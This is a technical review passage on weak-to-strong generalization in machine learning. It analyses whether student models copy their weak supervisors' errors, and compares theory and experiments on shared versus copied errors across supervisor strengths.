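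In this model, any function of the input is a sum of patterns of different degrees, where a higher degree means finer detail. The student learns coarse patterns first. A wide supervisor represents the coarse patterns well, and its errors lie mainly in patterns near the limit of what it can represent. A wider supervisor therefore makes finer errors, which take the student longer to learn.

When the truth consists of patterns of a single degree and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it, stopping the student's training at the right time makes its error roughly proportional to the square of the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette also prove that, if the truth is scaled to have an average square of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. The c = E row in the table above comes from these results, although real constants could shift the numbers. If the student's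 training never stops, it reproduces the supervisor and c is 1.

The best stopping time depends on the truth, and an experimenter might use the same one for every supervisor. Their formulas cover this case as well. Let d be the number of input dimensions, suppose the truth has degree two, and stop training once the student has learned patterns up to degree four. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the errors are:

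| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Student's error / supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d³ | 1/d | 1/d | 1 |
| d⁴ | 1/d² | 1/d² | 1 |
| d⁵ | 1/d³ | 1/d⁵ | 1/d² |
| d⁶ | 1/d⁴ | 1/d⁸ | 1/d⁴ |

The narrower supervisors' errors are coarse enough for the student to learn before training stops, while the wider supervisors' errors are mostly too fine. The ratio in the last column stays level and then falls, so there is no peak in the middle. The weakest supervisors make the errors that are easiest to learn, which contradicts the assumption behind the hypothesis.

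Early stopping does little to correct for what a supervisor leaves out. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, if part of the truth is too fine for the supervisor to represent, no stopping time can reduce the student's error by more than a constant factor. The student can filter out variation that the supervisor adds, but it cannot recover the missing part because the labels don't contain it. A language model might have learned the missing part in pretraining, but the student in this example starts from zero.

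The formulas rely on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for these networks, though it closely matched their simulations. A bigger limitation for testing the hypothesis is that their supervisors are weak for only one reason, while a small language model may also be weak because it has seen too few examples or learned a misleading shortcut.

### Students that do equally well with poor supervisors

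In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also analysed networks with random features, but with limited, noisy training data and a penalty on large weights. They asked how quickly the errors shrink as the supervisor trains on more true labels. The cause of the supervisor's weakness matters a great deal in their analysis. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits the noise, and its error may not shrink at all. Yet a student with a suitable penalty and number of features can filter out enough of this noise for its own error to shrink at the best rate any method could achieve.

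The third row of the table of predictions gives a simple case of this, in which the student's error is 0.04 whatever the supervisor's error, E. The share copied rises from 0.10 to 0.50 as E falls by the same factor, so the copied error stays constant. If the ceiling model makes no errors, PGR falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although all three students are equally good. This is only an illustration, because two students' errors can shrink at the same rate and still differ by a constant factor.

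Such students cannot improve on the rate of a supervisor whose size and penalty are already optimal. With unlimited weak labels, a student must have fewer features than its supervisor to achieve a better rate, which agrees with the argument that a large student with enough data copies everything. If the supervisor mainly underfits the truth rather than fitting noise, the student must instead have more features than the supervisor, and the range of suitable settings is narrower.

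Researchers can weaken a supervisor by making it smaller, giving it less data or letting it fit noise. Students could copy errors at different rates from supervisors that are equally accurate but were weakened in different ways, so a test of the hypothesis needs to vary strength in one way at a time.

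## Telling copied errors from shared errors

A student may repeat its supervisor's mistakes because it learned them from the weak labels (copied errors) or because it would have made them anyway, for instance on questions that are hard for every model (shared errors). Agreement on errors counts both, so it overstates copying.

### Why unrelated models fail on the same questions

Suppose a yes-or-no test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them hard. Two models each answer hard questions correctly half the time and easy ones 95% of the time, and neither influences the other. On average, each gets 100 hard questions and 40 easy ones wrong, an error rate of 14%. Both are wrong on about 50 of the hard questions and 2 of the easy ones. Each model therefore shares about 52 of the other's 140 errors, or 37%, without any copying. If each model's errors were spread randomly across all the questions, the figure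 would be 14%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this kind of overlap into two parts:

rate at which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, both models would be wrong on 2.0% of questions if their errors were independent, and the correlation adds 3.2 percentage points. Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 5%. The more accurate model would then share between a tenth and all of its errors with the other.

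Real models often make the same errors, even on questions with several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

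### A cleaner measure of copying

A better measure leaves out the questions that the student would probably have got wrong anyway:

1. Take the test questions on which the supervisor is wrong and the ceiling model is right.
2. Count how often the student gives the supervisor's answer.
3. Train another copy of the student on true labels with random flips, at the supervisor's error rate, and count how often it gives the supervisor's answer on the same questions.
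4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 250 of 1,000 questions, and the ceiling model is also wrong on 100 of those 250 but right on the other 150. The student repeats the supervisor's error on 90 of the 100 and 60 of the 150, so its agreement on errors is (90 + 60) / 250 = 60%. The random-flip student gets 15 of the 150 questions wrong. The weak labels therefore account for about 60 − 15 = 45 of the student's errors, which is 30% of the 150 questions the ceiling model gets right and 18% of all the supervisor's errors.

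The random-flip student is needed because the ceiling model may have answered some questions correctly by luck. A second ceiling model would get some of those questions wrong, and so would a student trained on any kind of noisy labels.

This control can make very weak supervisors look less harmful than they are. At error rates near 50%, the random-flip student hardly learns the task and gets many questions wrong. If it gets 45% of the selected questions wrong, the difference between the repeat rate and the control rate can't exceed 55 percentage points. This limit could lower the scores of the weakest supervisors enough to create a false peak at mid-strength. Dividing the difference by its maximum possible value would reduce the problem. With a repeat rate of 90% and a control rate of 45%, the result would be 45 / 55 = 82%.

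The measure also cannot detect copying on questions the ceiling model gets wrong, because there the weak label matches the answer the student already tends to give.

All of this requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, we can detect only some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example one that put the number 61 below 72 and another that put it above. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error. Even when it finds a shared error, it doesn't show whether one model learned it from the other.

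### Experiments with a control

Two distillation studies compared students with similar models that had no teacher. Both used true labels alongside the teacher's outputs, so neither tests pure weak-to-strong training.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured how often a student agreed with its teacher's errors, then subtracted how often control models agreed with them. One control was an independently trained twin of the teacher. The other was distilled the same way as the student, but with equal probabilities for every answer in place of the teacher's outputs.

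In one experiment, the teachers classified small photographs. Ordinary teachers raised agreement on errors by only about 0.2 percentage points over the better control. Teachers trained on randomly altered photographs raised it by about 12 points, although they were more accurate on new images (64% against 61%). This is probably because the ordinary teachers were right on 99.98% of the training images, leaving almost no mistakes to copy, while the other teachers were right on only 84%. The number of errors a student copies thus depends on the errors in its training labels, and the teacher's test accuracy can be a poor guide to those. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels new examples, so its mistakes reach the student.

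Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, studied models that decide whether a spray of particles, called a jet, came from a top quark. One teacher, ParT, wrongly accepted roughly 500 of about 200,000 jets that did not. A small student trained only on true labels accepted 329 of those 500, and after distillation from ParT it accepted 372. Nearly nine in ten of the errors it shared with ParT would therefore have occurred without distillation. On the jets that ParT classified correctly, distillation cut the student's mistakes from 185 to 87.

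The extra 43 errors appear to come from the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, students were more likely to accept it if they had learned from the teacher that accepted it. Swapping teachers is a good test of copying because the difficulty of the jet stays the same.

Across five students, ParT added an average of 43 repeated errors, about 9% of its own errors, and the strongest of six teachers added 21, about 7% of its own. All six teachers were very accurate, so the comparison covers only the strong end of the range the hypothesis describes.

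### Similarity before training and gain after it

The largest relevant study of weak-to-strong training is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). It used four supervisors (roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters), three students (7 to 9 billion) and 15 language tasks, for 180 training runs in total. They tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicted how much the student improved.

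Their similarity measure is called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. For one question, it is the sum over all options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), and CAPA uses the average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach:

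chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). On yes-or-no questions, m is 1. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive value means that they agree more often.

CAPA adjusts for accuracy but not for difficulty. The two unrelated models in the earlier example agree on 82.4% of questions, if each states its answers with certainty. Their chance agreement is 0.86² + 0.14² = 75.9%, so their CAPA is 6.5 / 24.1 = 0.27. A positive CAPA is therefore not evidence that one model influenced the other. It can also arise by luck on a small test. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) checks for this by simulating pairs of independent models, using a simpler version of the measure.

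Goel and colleagues found that students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation fell to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore accounts for about 72% of the variation in gain before the adjustment, but only about 12% of the variation that remains after it.

There is some theoretical reason to expect such a link. In the linear model of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, students with features like their supervisor's gain less when both train on the same mix of data. But the experiment is correlational, and Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making models less similar without making them less capable. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks and very little between model pairs on the same task.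 The 180 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent comparisons, and any other difference between tasks could contribute to the correlation.

Goel and colleagues measured gain over the student's initial accuracy, with only a simple classifier trained on top of it, rather than over the supervisor's accuracy as PGR does. This matters because a student that starts near chance will look unlike any competent supervisor and will also have the most to gain. Goel and colleagues also measured similarity before training, whereas misfit is measured afterward, so their similarity scores can't show what the student learned from the labels.

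### Errors that only the supervisor made

Goel and colleagues also took the first step of the cleaner measure by sorting the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Every task had only two possible answers, so whenever the student and the supervisor were both wrong, they gave the same answer.

Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of those errors. Combining this figure with the average accuracies gives a rough picture of 1,000 questions:

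| Which model was wrong | Questions | Student's error rate | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 763 | 3% | 21 |
| Supervisor only | 100 | 28% | 28 |
| Ceiling model only | 29 | 58% | 17 |
| Both | 108 | 88% | 95 |

The student repeated about 123 of the supervisor's 208 errors, so agreement on errors was around 59%. But 95 of these were on questions that the ceiling model also got wrong. Only the other 28, or about 13% of the supervisor's errors, are clear candidates for copying. The counts are approximate because they combine averages over different tasks and model pairs.

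Even some of these 28 errors may not come from the supervisor. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of a model's predictions changed when they trained it on true labels for a different half of the data. If accuracy stays the same, half of those changes turn right answers into wrong ones, or 50 per 1,000 questions. Suppose half of these 50 fall among the 100 questions that only the supervisor got wrong, which is plausible if those questions are fairly hard. A second ceiling model would then get 25 of the 100 wrong, almost as many as the student did. Goel and colleagues did not train a student on randomly flipped labels, so we cannot tell from their data how many of the 28 errors were copied.

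They may also have reduced copying by training with the confidence loss, whereas the hypothesis is about plain fine-tuning. Students repeated about 44% of the errors that only the supervisor made on training examples, compared with 28% on new questions. Some of the wrong labels that students learned therefore did not carry over to new questions.

On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that supervisors pass on knowledge that the ceiling model lacks. For comparison, they report that students were right only 12% of the time on questions that both models got wrong, and they attribute that rate largely to random changes between training runs. The comparison probably exaggerates the supervisor's effect, because questions that both models get wrong are likely to be harder, and answers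 to them less likely to change.

The students that learned more from their supervisors' correct answers also repeated more of the supervisors' mistakes. On average across the four supervisors, the student Gemma-2-9B was right on 47% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, and repeated 30% of the errors that only the supervisor made. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 38% and 26%, and Llama-3.1-8B was in between on both. One would expect this if students cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones, but a student whose answers vary more between training runs would show the same pattern.

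### More capable models make more similar errors

Goel and colleagues then looked at how 130 language models answered the same questions from two sets of difficult tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training.

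Kim and colleagues independently found the same trend. In a set of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The rate was higher for more accurate pairs, even after the researchers accounted for developer, architecture and size.

Capable models may make similar errors because they mostly fail only the hardest questions. Goel and colleagues checked this by grouping questions by how many models failed them, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. Flawed questions could also contribute. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as a possible cause of shared errors, along with common misconceptions and biases from similar pretraining data.

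The trend also depends on the measure of similarity. One that compares the models' full probability distributions, without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear rise. Both studies tested models without first training them on one another's labels, so the trend concerns shared errors and provides little evidence about copying.

### Near-peer supervisors

A near-peer supervisor is almost as capable as its student. If errors become more alike as models improve, the two will share many blind spots. The student will then gain little from supervision and agree with most of its supervisor's errors. Imitation would produce the same pattern.

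The next table shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes a ceiling model that is wrong on 120 of 1,000 questions, including 100 that every supervisor also gets wrong. The student makes all of the ceiling model's errors and copies 20% of its supervisor's other errors.

| Supervisor accuracy | Errors shared with ceiling model | Other errors | Errors copied | Agreement on errors | Student's gain over supervisor |
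|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18 points |
| 75% | 100 | 150 | 30 | 52% | 10 points |
| 85% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 73% | 2 points |

Agreement on errors rises from 43% to 73% even though the share of errors copied stays the same and the number copied falls. Someone relying on agreement would conclude that the best supervisor's errors are the easiest to copy. In an experiment with only the two weaker supervisors, the rise between them could look like the start of a mid-strength peak.

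The distinction also affects how to fix the errors. A better supervisor removes copied errors, but not errors that the student would make even with true labels. Fixing those requires a better student or more training data.

The experiments by Goel and colleagues cannot show how copying changes with supervisor strength, because their supervisors covered a narrow range of sizes. On average, the supervisors were right 79% of the time and the ceiling models 86%. Goel and colleagues also tried three weaker supervisors but excluded them from the analysis, because some were less accurate than the student was at the start, and training on their labels made the student worse. Those runs would have helped show whether students copy fewer errors from very weak supervisors.

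## What happens as the supervisor's size is varied

The most direct way to look for a mid-strength peak is to keep the student fixed and vary its supervisor. Researchers have done this several times, usually to answer other questions. None counted copied errors while controlling for shared ones, so the evidence is indirect, such as PGR, accuracy that falls during training, and the student's total error.

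### Three tasks in the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues varied the size of both models, using a family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. With plain fine-tuning, PGR depended on supervisor size as follows:

| Task | PGR with the smallest supervisors | PGR with larger supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | Above 0.2, even with much larger students | Rises with supervisor size, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
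| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 | Rises substantially, and can exceed 0.4 when the gap between the models is small |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | Usually about 0.1 | Almost never above 0.2, even when the gap is small |

They describe no dip for mid-strength supervisors on any of the three tasks.

These results also indicate how far a given student falls short of its ceiling, which is the same with every supervisor. The shortfall is (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor score). On the language tasks and in chess, both factors shrink as the supervisor grows, so the shortfall is largest with the weakest supervisors. For example, if the ceiling is 90%, the student falls 22.5 points short with a 60% accurate supervisor and a PGR of 0.25, but only 5 points short with an 80% accurate supervisor and a PGR of 0.5.

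The chess results illustrate that students can lose accuracy for reasons other than copying their supervisors' errors. With the smallest supervisors, students' accuracy stayed roughly flat as the students grew, so PGR fell because the ceiling rose. Some students of much weaker supervisors played worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors less often, so closer imitation cannot explain the fall in PGR.

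The trend in agreement is more favourable to the hypothesis. Larger students agree less with their supervisors' errors, which Burns and colleagues summarise as an effect of the gap between the two models. A smaller supervisor also widens that gap. If it has the same effect, students repeat the smallest share of errors from the weakest supervisors. The number of copied errors could then peak with mid-strength supervisors, even though the share keeps rising with supervisor strength. However, shared errors would produce the same trend.

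### Students that get worse during training

If a student's accuracy rises and then falls while it trains on weak labels, the later training has probably taught it some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. On the chatbot preference task, students with supervisors close to their own size usually improved throughout training. Students with much smaller supervisors often improved at first but began to get worse well before they had seen every example once. They could not have memorised examples through repetition, so they had more likely learned something general about how the supervisor errs.

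To measure how much performance students lost late in training, the researchers compared each student's final version with its best earlier version. They chose the best version using the true answers, which would not be available in practice. Choosing this version raised PGR by about 0.05 on the preference task and 0.15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, its PGR was also 0.10 higher than that of versions chosen for agreement with held-out weak labels. The true gains may be slightly smaller, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

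This pattern is evidence against the hypothesis, which implies that the weakest supervisors' errors should act like noise. When the same researchers added random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A decline in accuracy at large gaps between supervisor and student suggests that even the weakest supervisors made errors that students could learn.

A decline would also be harder to detect when the gap is small, because the student has little accuracy to lose by copying the supervisor. The widest gaps pair the largest students with the smallest supervisors, so the decline may partly reflect how quickly large students learn.

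### The confidence loss

The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues designed to discourage imitation, gives another way to estimate how much harm it does. The method adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding cut-off moves so that exactly half the predictions in each batch round to 1. This stops training from reinforcing a student's tendency to approve everything, but it assumes that the two answers are equally common.

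The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the two targets:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.9 chance of being correct and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. When α is 0.1, the target is 0.81, so training pushes the student towards the supervisor's answer. The target falls to 0.45 when α is 0.5, and to about 0.23 when α is 0.75. If the cut-off is 0.5, then once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can move the target past 0.5 to the side opposite the student's rounded answer. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, while the student is still learning what the task is.

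With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size, and smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain fine-tuning. It also reduced the decline in performance during training. When the size gap was large, using true answers instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training raised PGR by 0.15 with plain fine-tuning but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

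When EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on its pair of models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, it did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI roughly estimates that its models correspond to a part of the GPT-4 family sweep where the confidence loss also made little difference.

For the largest students, a method that discourages imitation helped most when the supervisor was weakest. Such a method should help most where imitation does the most harm, so imitation appears to have done the most harm with the weakest supervisors, not with mid-strength ones.

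However, the confidence loss might also help a student that hasn't learned to imitate the supervisor's errors. A student trained on very noisy labels will be unsure of many of its correct answers, and reinforcing those answers could make it more accurate even if the noise is random. Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, but any gain in accuracy on those questions would also reduce agreement.

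In a few settings, the student's agreement with its supervisor even fell below its accuracy, which can happen only if the student rejects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Questions the supervisor gets right add equally to the student's agreement and accuracy, and on the rest the student either agrees with the supervisor or is right. So the confidence loss can remove most of the errors a student would otherwise share with its supervisor, but we can't tell from these results how many of those shared errors the student had copied.

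### Chains of supervisors

A very weak supervisor can train a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for a still larger one, and so on. If students imitated the errors of mid-strength supervisors especially readily, the middle steps of this chain would probably do damage.

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of supervisors in chess, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. The chain improved performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for large students. As the gap between the first supervisor and the student widened, accuracy kept rising with the chain but stayed flat with direct training. The chain gave only small improvements on the language tasks in preliminary tests, and none on chatbot preferences.

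In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a similar chess experiment with open Qwen3 models. Their first supervisor, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the right move in 6.9% of puzzles. The next table gives the accuracy of three students.

| Student's parameters | Direct training on the first supervisor's labels | Training through a chain | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
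| 4 billion | 27.0% | 30.1% | 36.2% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% | 40.0% |

The chain did slightly better than direct training at every size. In the chain, the 8-billion-parameter model supervised the largest student. That model was 34.2% accurate, about five times as accurate as the first supervisor, but the student gained only 1 point, perhaps because direct training had already brought it within 2 points of the result with true labels.

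Neither experiment shows that training through mid-strength supervisors makes results worse. But the intermediate supervisors in a chain learned from weak labels, so their errors may differ from those of equally accurate models trained on true answers. The extra puzzles may also account for part of the benefit in the first experiment.

### Eight supervisors for one molecular model

The molecular experiments by Charikar and colleagues compare more supervisor sizes for a single student than the other experiments do. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, with a width of 768 (the number of values it uses to represent each part of its input). The supervisors had two layers and widths from 8 to 96, and were pretrained for 2 passes, compared with 100 for MolBERT. The researchers trained a final linear layer on top of each model.

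The table shows the student's average squared error on three properties: lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water), solubility in water, and the energy change when the molecule dissolves. Each figure is the average over three splits of the data into training and test sets, followed by the standard deviation.

| Supervisor's width | Lipophilicity | Solubility | Energy change |
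|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.240 ± 0.031 | 3.42 ± 0.08 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.187 ± 0.030 | 3.44 ± 0.14 | 9.5 ± 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.195 ± 0.048 | 1.88 ± 0.22 | 7.4 ± 1.1 |
| 24 | 1.120 ± 0.026 | 1.63 ± 0.31 | 6.6 ± 1.3 |
| 32 | 1.130 ± 0.022 | 1.66 ± 0.22 | 5.0 ± 0.6 |
| 48 | 1.129 ± 0.042 | 1.46 ± 0.19 | 4.5 ± 0.4 |
| 64 | 1.144 ± 0.012 | 1.52 ± 0.23 | 3.8 ± 0.6 |
| 96 | 1.071 ± 0.049 | 1.39 ± 0.09 | 4.8 ± 2.3 |

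The student's error does not clearly peak at intermediate supervisor sizes for any of the three properties. On lipophilicity it rises by 0.023 between widths 24 and 64, but that is about the size of the standard deviations, and even the highest error in that range is well below the error at width 8.

These figures come closer to measuring copied error than PGR does. Li and Cai treat a student's error as the floor plus the transmitted error. The floor is the same in every row because the student is the same, so any change down a column would be a change in transmitted error. On solubility, for example, the transmitted error would be about 2 units lower with the widest supervisor than with the narrowest. With limited data, this holds only roughly.

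The results don't show what share of the supervisor's error the student copied, because the tables leave out the supervisors' own errors. They also provide little evidence about supervisors that guess. A regression model with no information about a molecule minimises its squared error by always predicting the average, and a student can copy this rule perfectly, so very weak supervisors in regression are unlikely to make the noisy errors that the hypothesis predicts.

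### Twenty-four supervisors for one language model

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, ran a much larger sweep on language-model pretraining. They trained 24 supervisors, combining four model sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) with six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each supervised the same student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. The task was to predict the next token, and the student learned from the supervisor's probabilities for every possible token.

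The main measure of performance was perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The student reached 12.2 when trained on real text alone.

The next table covers the smallest supervisors when the student is trained only on their predictions. The student's perplexities are calculated from the percentage changes that Lu and Liu report.

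| Supervisor's training tokens | Supervisor's perplexity | Student's perplexity | Change from training on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.6 | 69% worse |
| 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.1 | 32% worse |
| 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.9 | 22% worse |
| 80 billion | 14.0 | 14.1 | 16% worse |
| 100 billion | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14% worse |
| 300 billion | 12.5 | 13.1 | 7% worse |

Each student ended up almost exactly as good as its supervisor, except with the best supervisor, where the student was somewhat worse. The weakest supervisors therefore did the most harm. This is what one would expect if students copied nearly everything, and the conditions favoured copying because the students started from random weights and trained on a lot of data.

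In their main experiments, Lu and Liu combined the supervisor's predictions with the real next tokens and chose the best mixture for each supervisor. Most supervisors then helped the student, including many weaker than it. Only two, the models with 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on just 10 billion tokens, made it worse on all three measures: perplexity on similar text, perplexity on other kinds of text, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks. With the weakest supervisor, the student's perplexity on similar text was 2.9% worse than with real text alone. The real text probably corrected many errors that the student would otherwise have copied.

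Larger supervisors did less harm to an 8-billion-parameter student, again with real text mixed in. The student's perplexity on similar text worsened by 3.2% with a supervisor of 0.7 billion parameters, 1.9% with one of 1.7 billion, and 0.6% with one of 3.8 billion. It improved by 0.8% with a supervisor of the student's own size.

When the student trained only on the smallest supervisors' predictions, its benchmark accuracy was 1.8% worse than the baseline with the supervisor trained on 80 billion tokens, 3.3% worse at 100 billion and 0.3% worse at 300 billion. The drop at 100 billion is the one small reversal in the data, and it is probably noise because perplexity improved steadily over the same range.

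### Smaller sweeps in mathematics and vision

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems with three supervisors of different strengths. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the student when its answer matched the supervisor's. The table reports accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the PGR calculated from these scores.

| Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy, weak labels | Student accuracy, true labels | Shortfall (percentage points) | PGR |
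|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 1.4 | 0.94 |
| 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 1.6 | 0.83 |

The shortfall hardly changes, and PGR falls mainly because the gap narrows. Weak labels may do little harm here because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Unless the student happens to reach the same wrong answer as its supervisor, it earns no reward for the error and so doesn't learn to copy it.

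*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) varied the strength of an image classifier, AlexNet, by stopping its training at different points. The students recovered a large part of the gap when the supervisor was close to their ceiling of 74% accuracy, and little when it was further below it. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which used a modified training method, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. In both papers, as in the language and chess sweeps, students did better with stronger supervisors.

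In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, a study of computer vision, Li, Chai and Heide (2026) found that mid-strength supervisors were the most useful. They added a supervisor's predictions to ordinary training on true labels and measured how quickly the student reached a fixed level of performance.

| Task | No supervisor | Weakest supervisor | Middle supervisor | Strongest supervisor |
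|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 19 epochs | 37 epochs | 4 epochs | Not tested with this student |
| Detecting objects | 10 epochs | 9 epochs | 6 epochs | 9 epochs |
| Generating images | 16,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 16,000 steps |

For object detection, the three supervisors were copies of one network saved after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), so differences in architecture cannot explain the result.

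The study measured speed rather than copied errors. The student had little opportunity to copy because it always had the true labels, and the supervisor's influence ended once the student outperformed it. The most relevant finding is how closely students matched their supervisors' predictions when classifying photographs. Adding the weakest supervisor's predictions reduced the student's KL divergence from them by 7%, compared with 4% for the middle supervisor. Li and colleagues conclude that a very weak supervisor's predictions are easy to imitate but not very informative. They caution against comparing the divergences themselves between supervisors, so the two percentages are only a rough guide, but they are no evidence that the middle supervisor was the easiest to imitate.

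### How a sweep could miss a peak

The GPT-4 family results for language tasks are medians over 22 tasks, and a median can hide dips that occur at different supervisor sizes. In this invented example, PGR dips on every task, but the median rises steadily:

| Task | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
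| Hard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

This could easily happen if the hypothesis were true, since a model that is middling on an easy task may be close to guessing on a hard one. Burns and colleagues also plotted accuracy on each of the 22 tasks separately, and such dips would be visible in those plots. Finding them reliably would require aligning the tasks by the supervisor's accuracy instead of its size.

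A sweep with few supervisors could also miss a narrow peak that falls between two of them, and the mathematics and vision experiments had only three each. For supervisors near the ceiling, PGR is too noisy to show whether copying has begun to decline. In the models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the number of weak labels can make a student's gain rise and fall. This is less of a concern here because Burns and colleagues gave supervisors of every size the same number of examples to label.

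A supervisor's size is also an imperfect guide to the kind of errors it makes. Lu and Liu varied both size and training data, so some of their supervisors are about equally good on one measure but weak for different reasons. The last two columns below show how much worse the student became when it trained only on each supervisor's predictions.

| Supervisor | Perplexity on similar text | Perplexity on other text | Harm to student, similar text | Harm to student, other text |
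|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 12.5 | 16.1 | 7% | 5% |
| 8 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 12.8 | 18.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.7 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 14.0 | 18.4 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 14.4 | 22.0 | 21% | 42% |

In each pair, the large supervisor with little training did much more harm on other kinds of text than the small, well-trained one, although the two were nearly equal on similar text. The large supervisor itself also performed worse on those other kinds of text, which explains at least part of the difference. So the shape of a curve plotting harm against supervisor strength could also depend on which test the researchers used to rank the supervisors.

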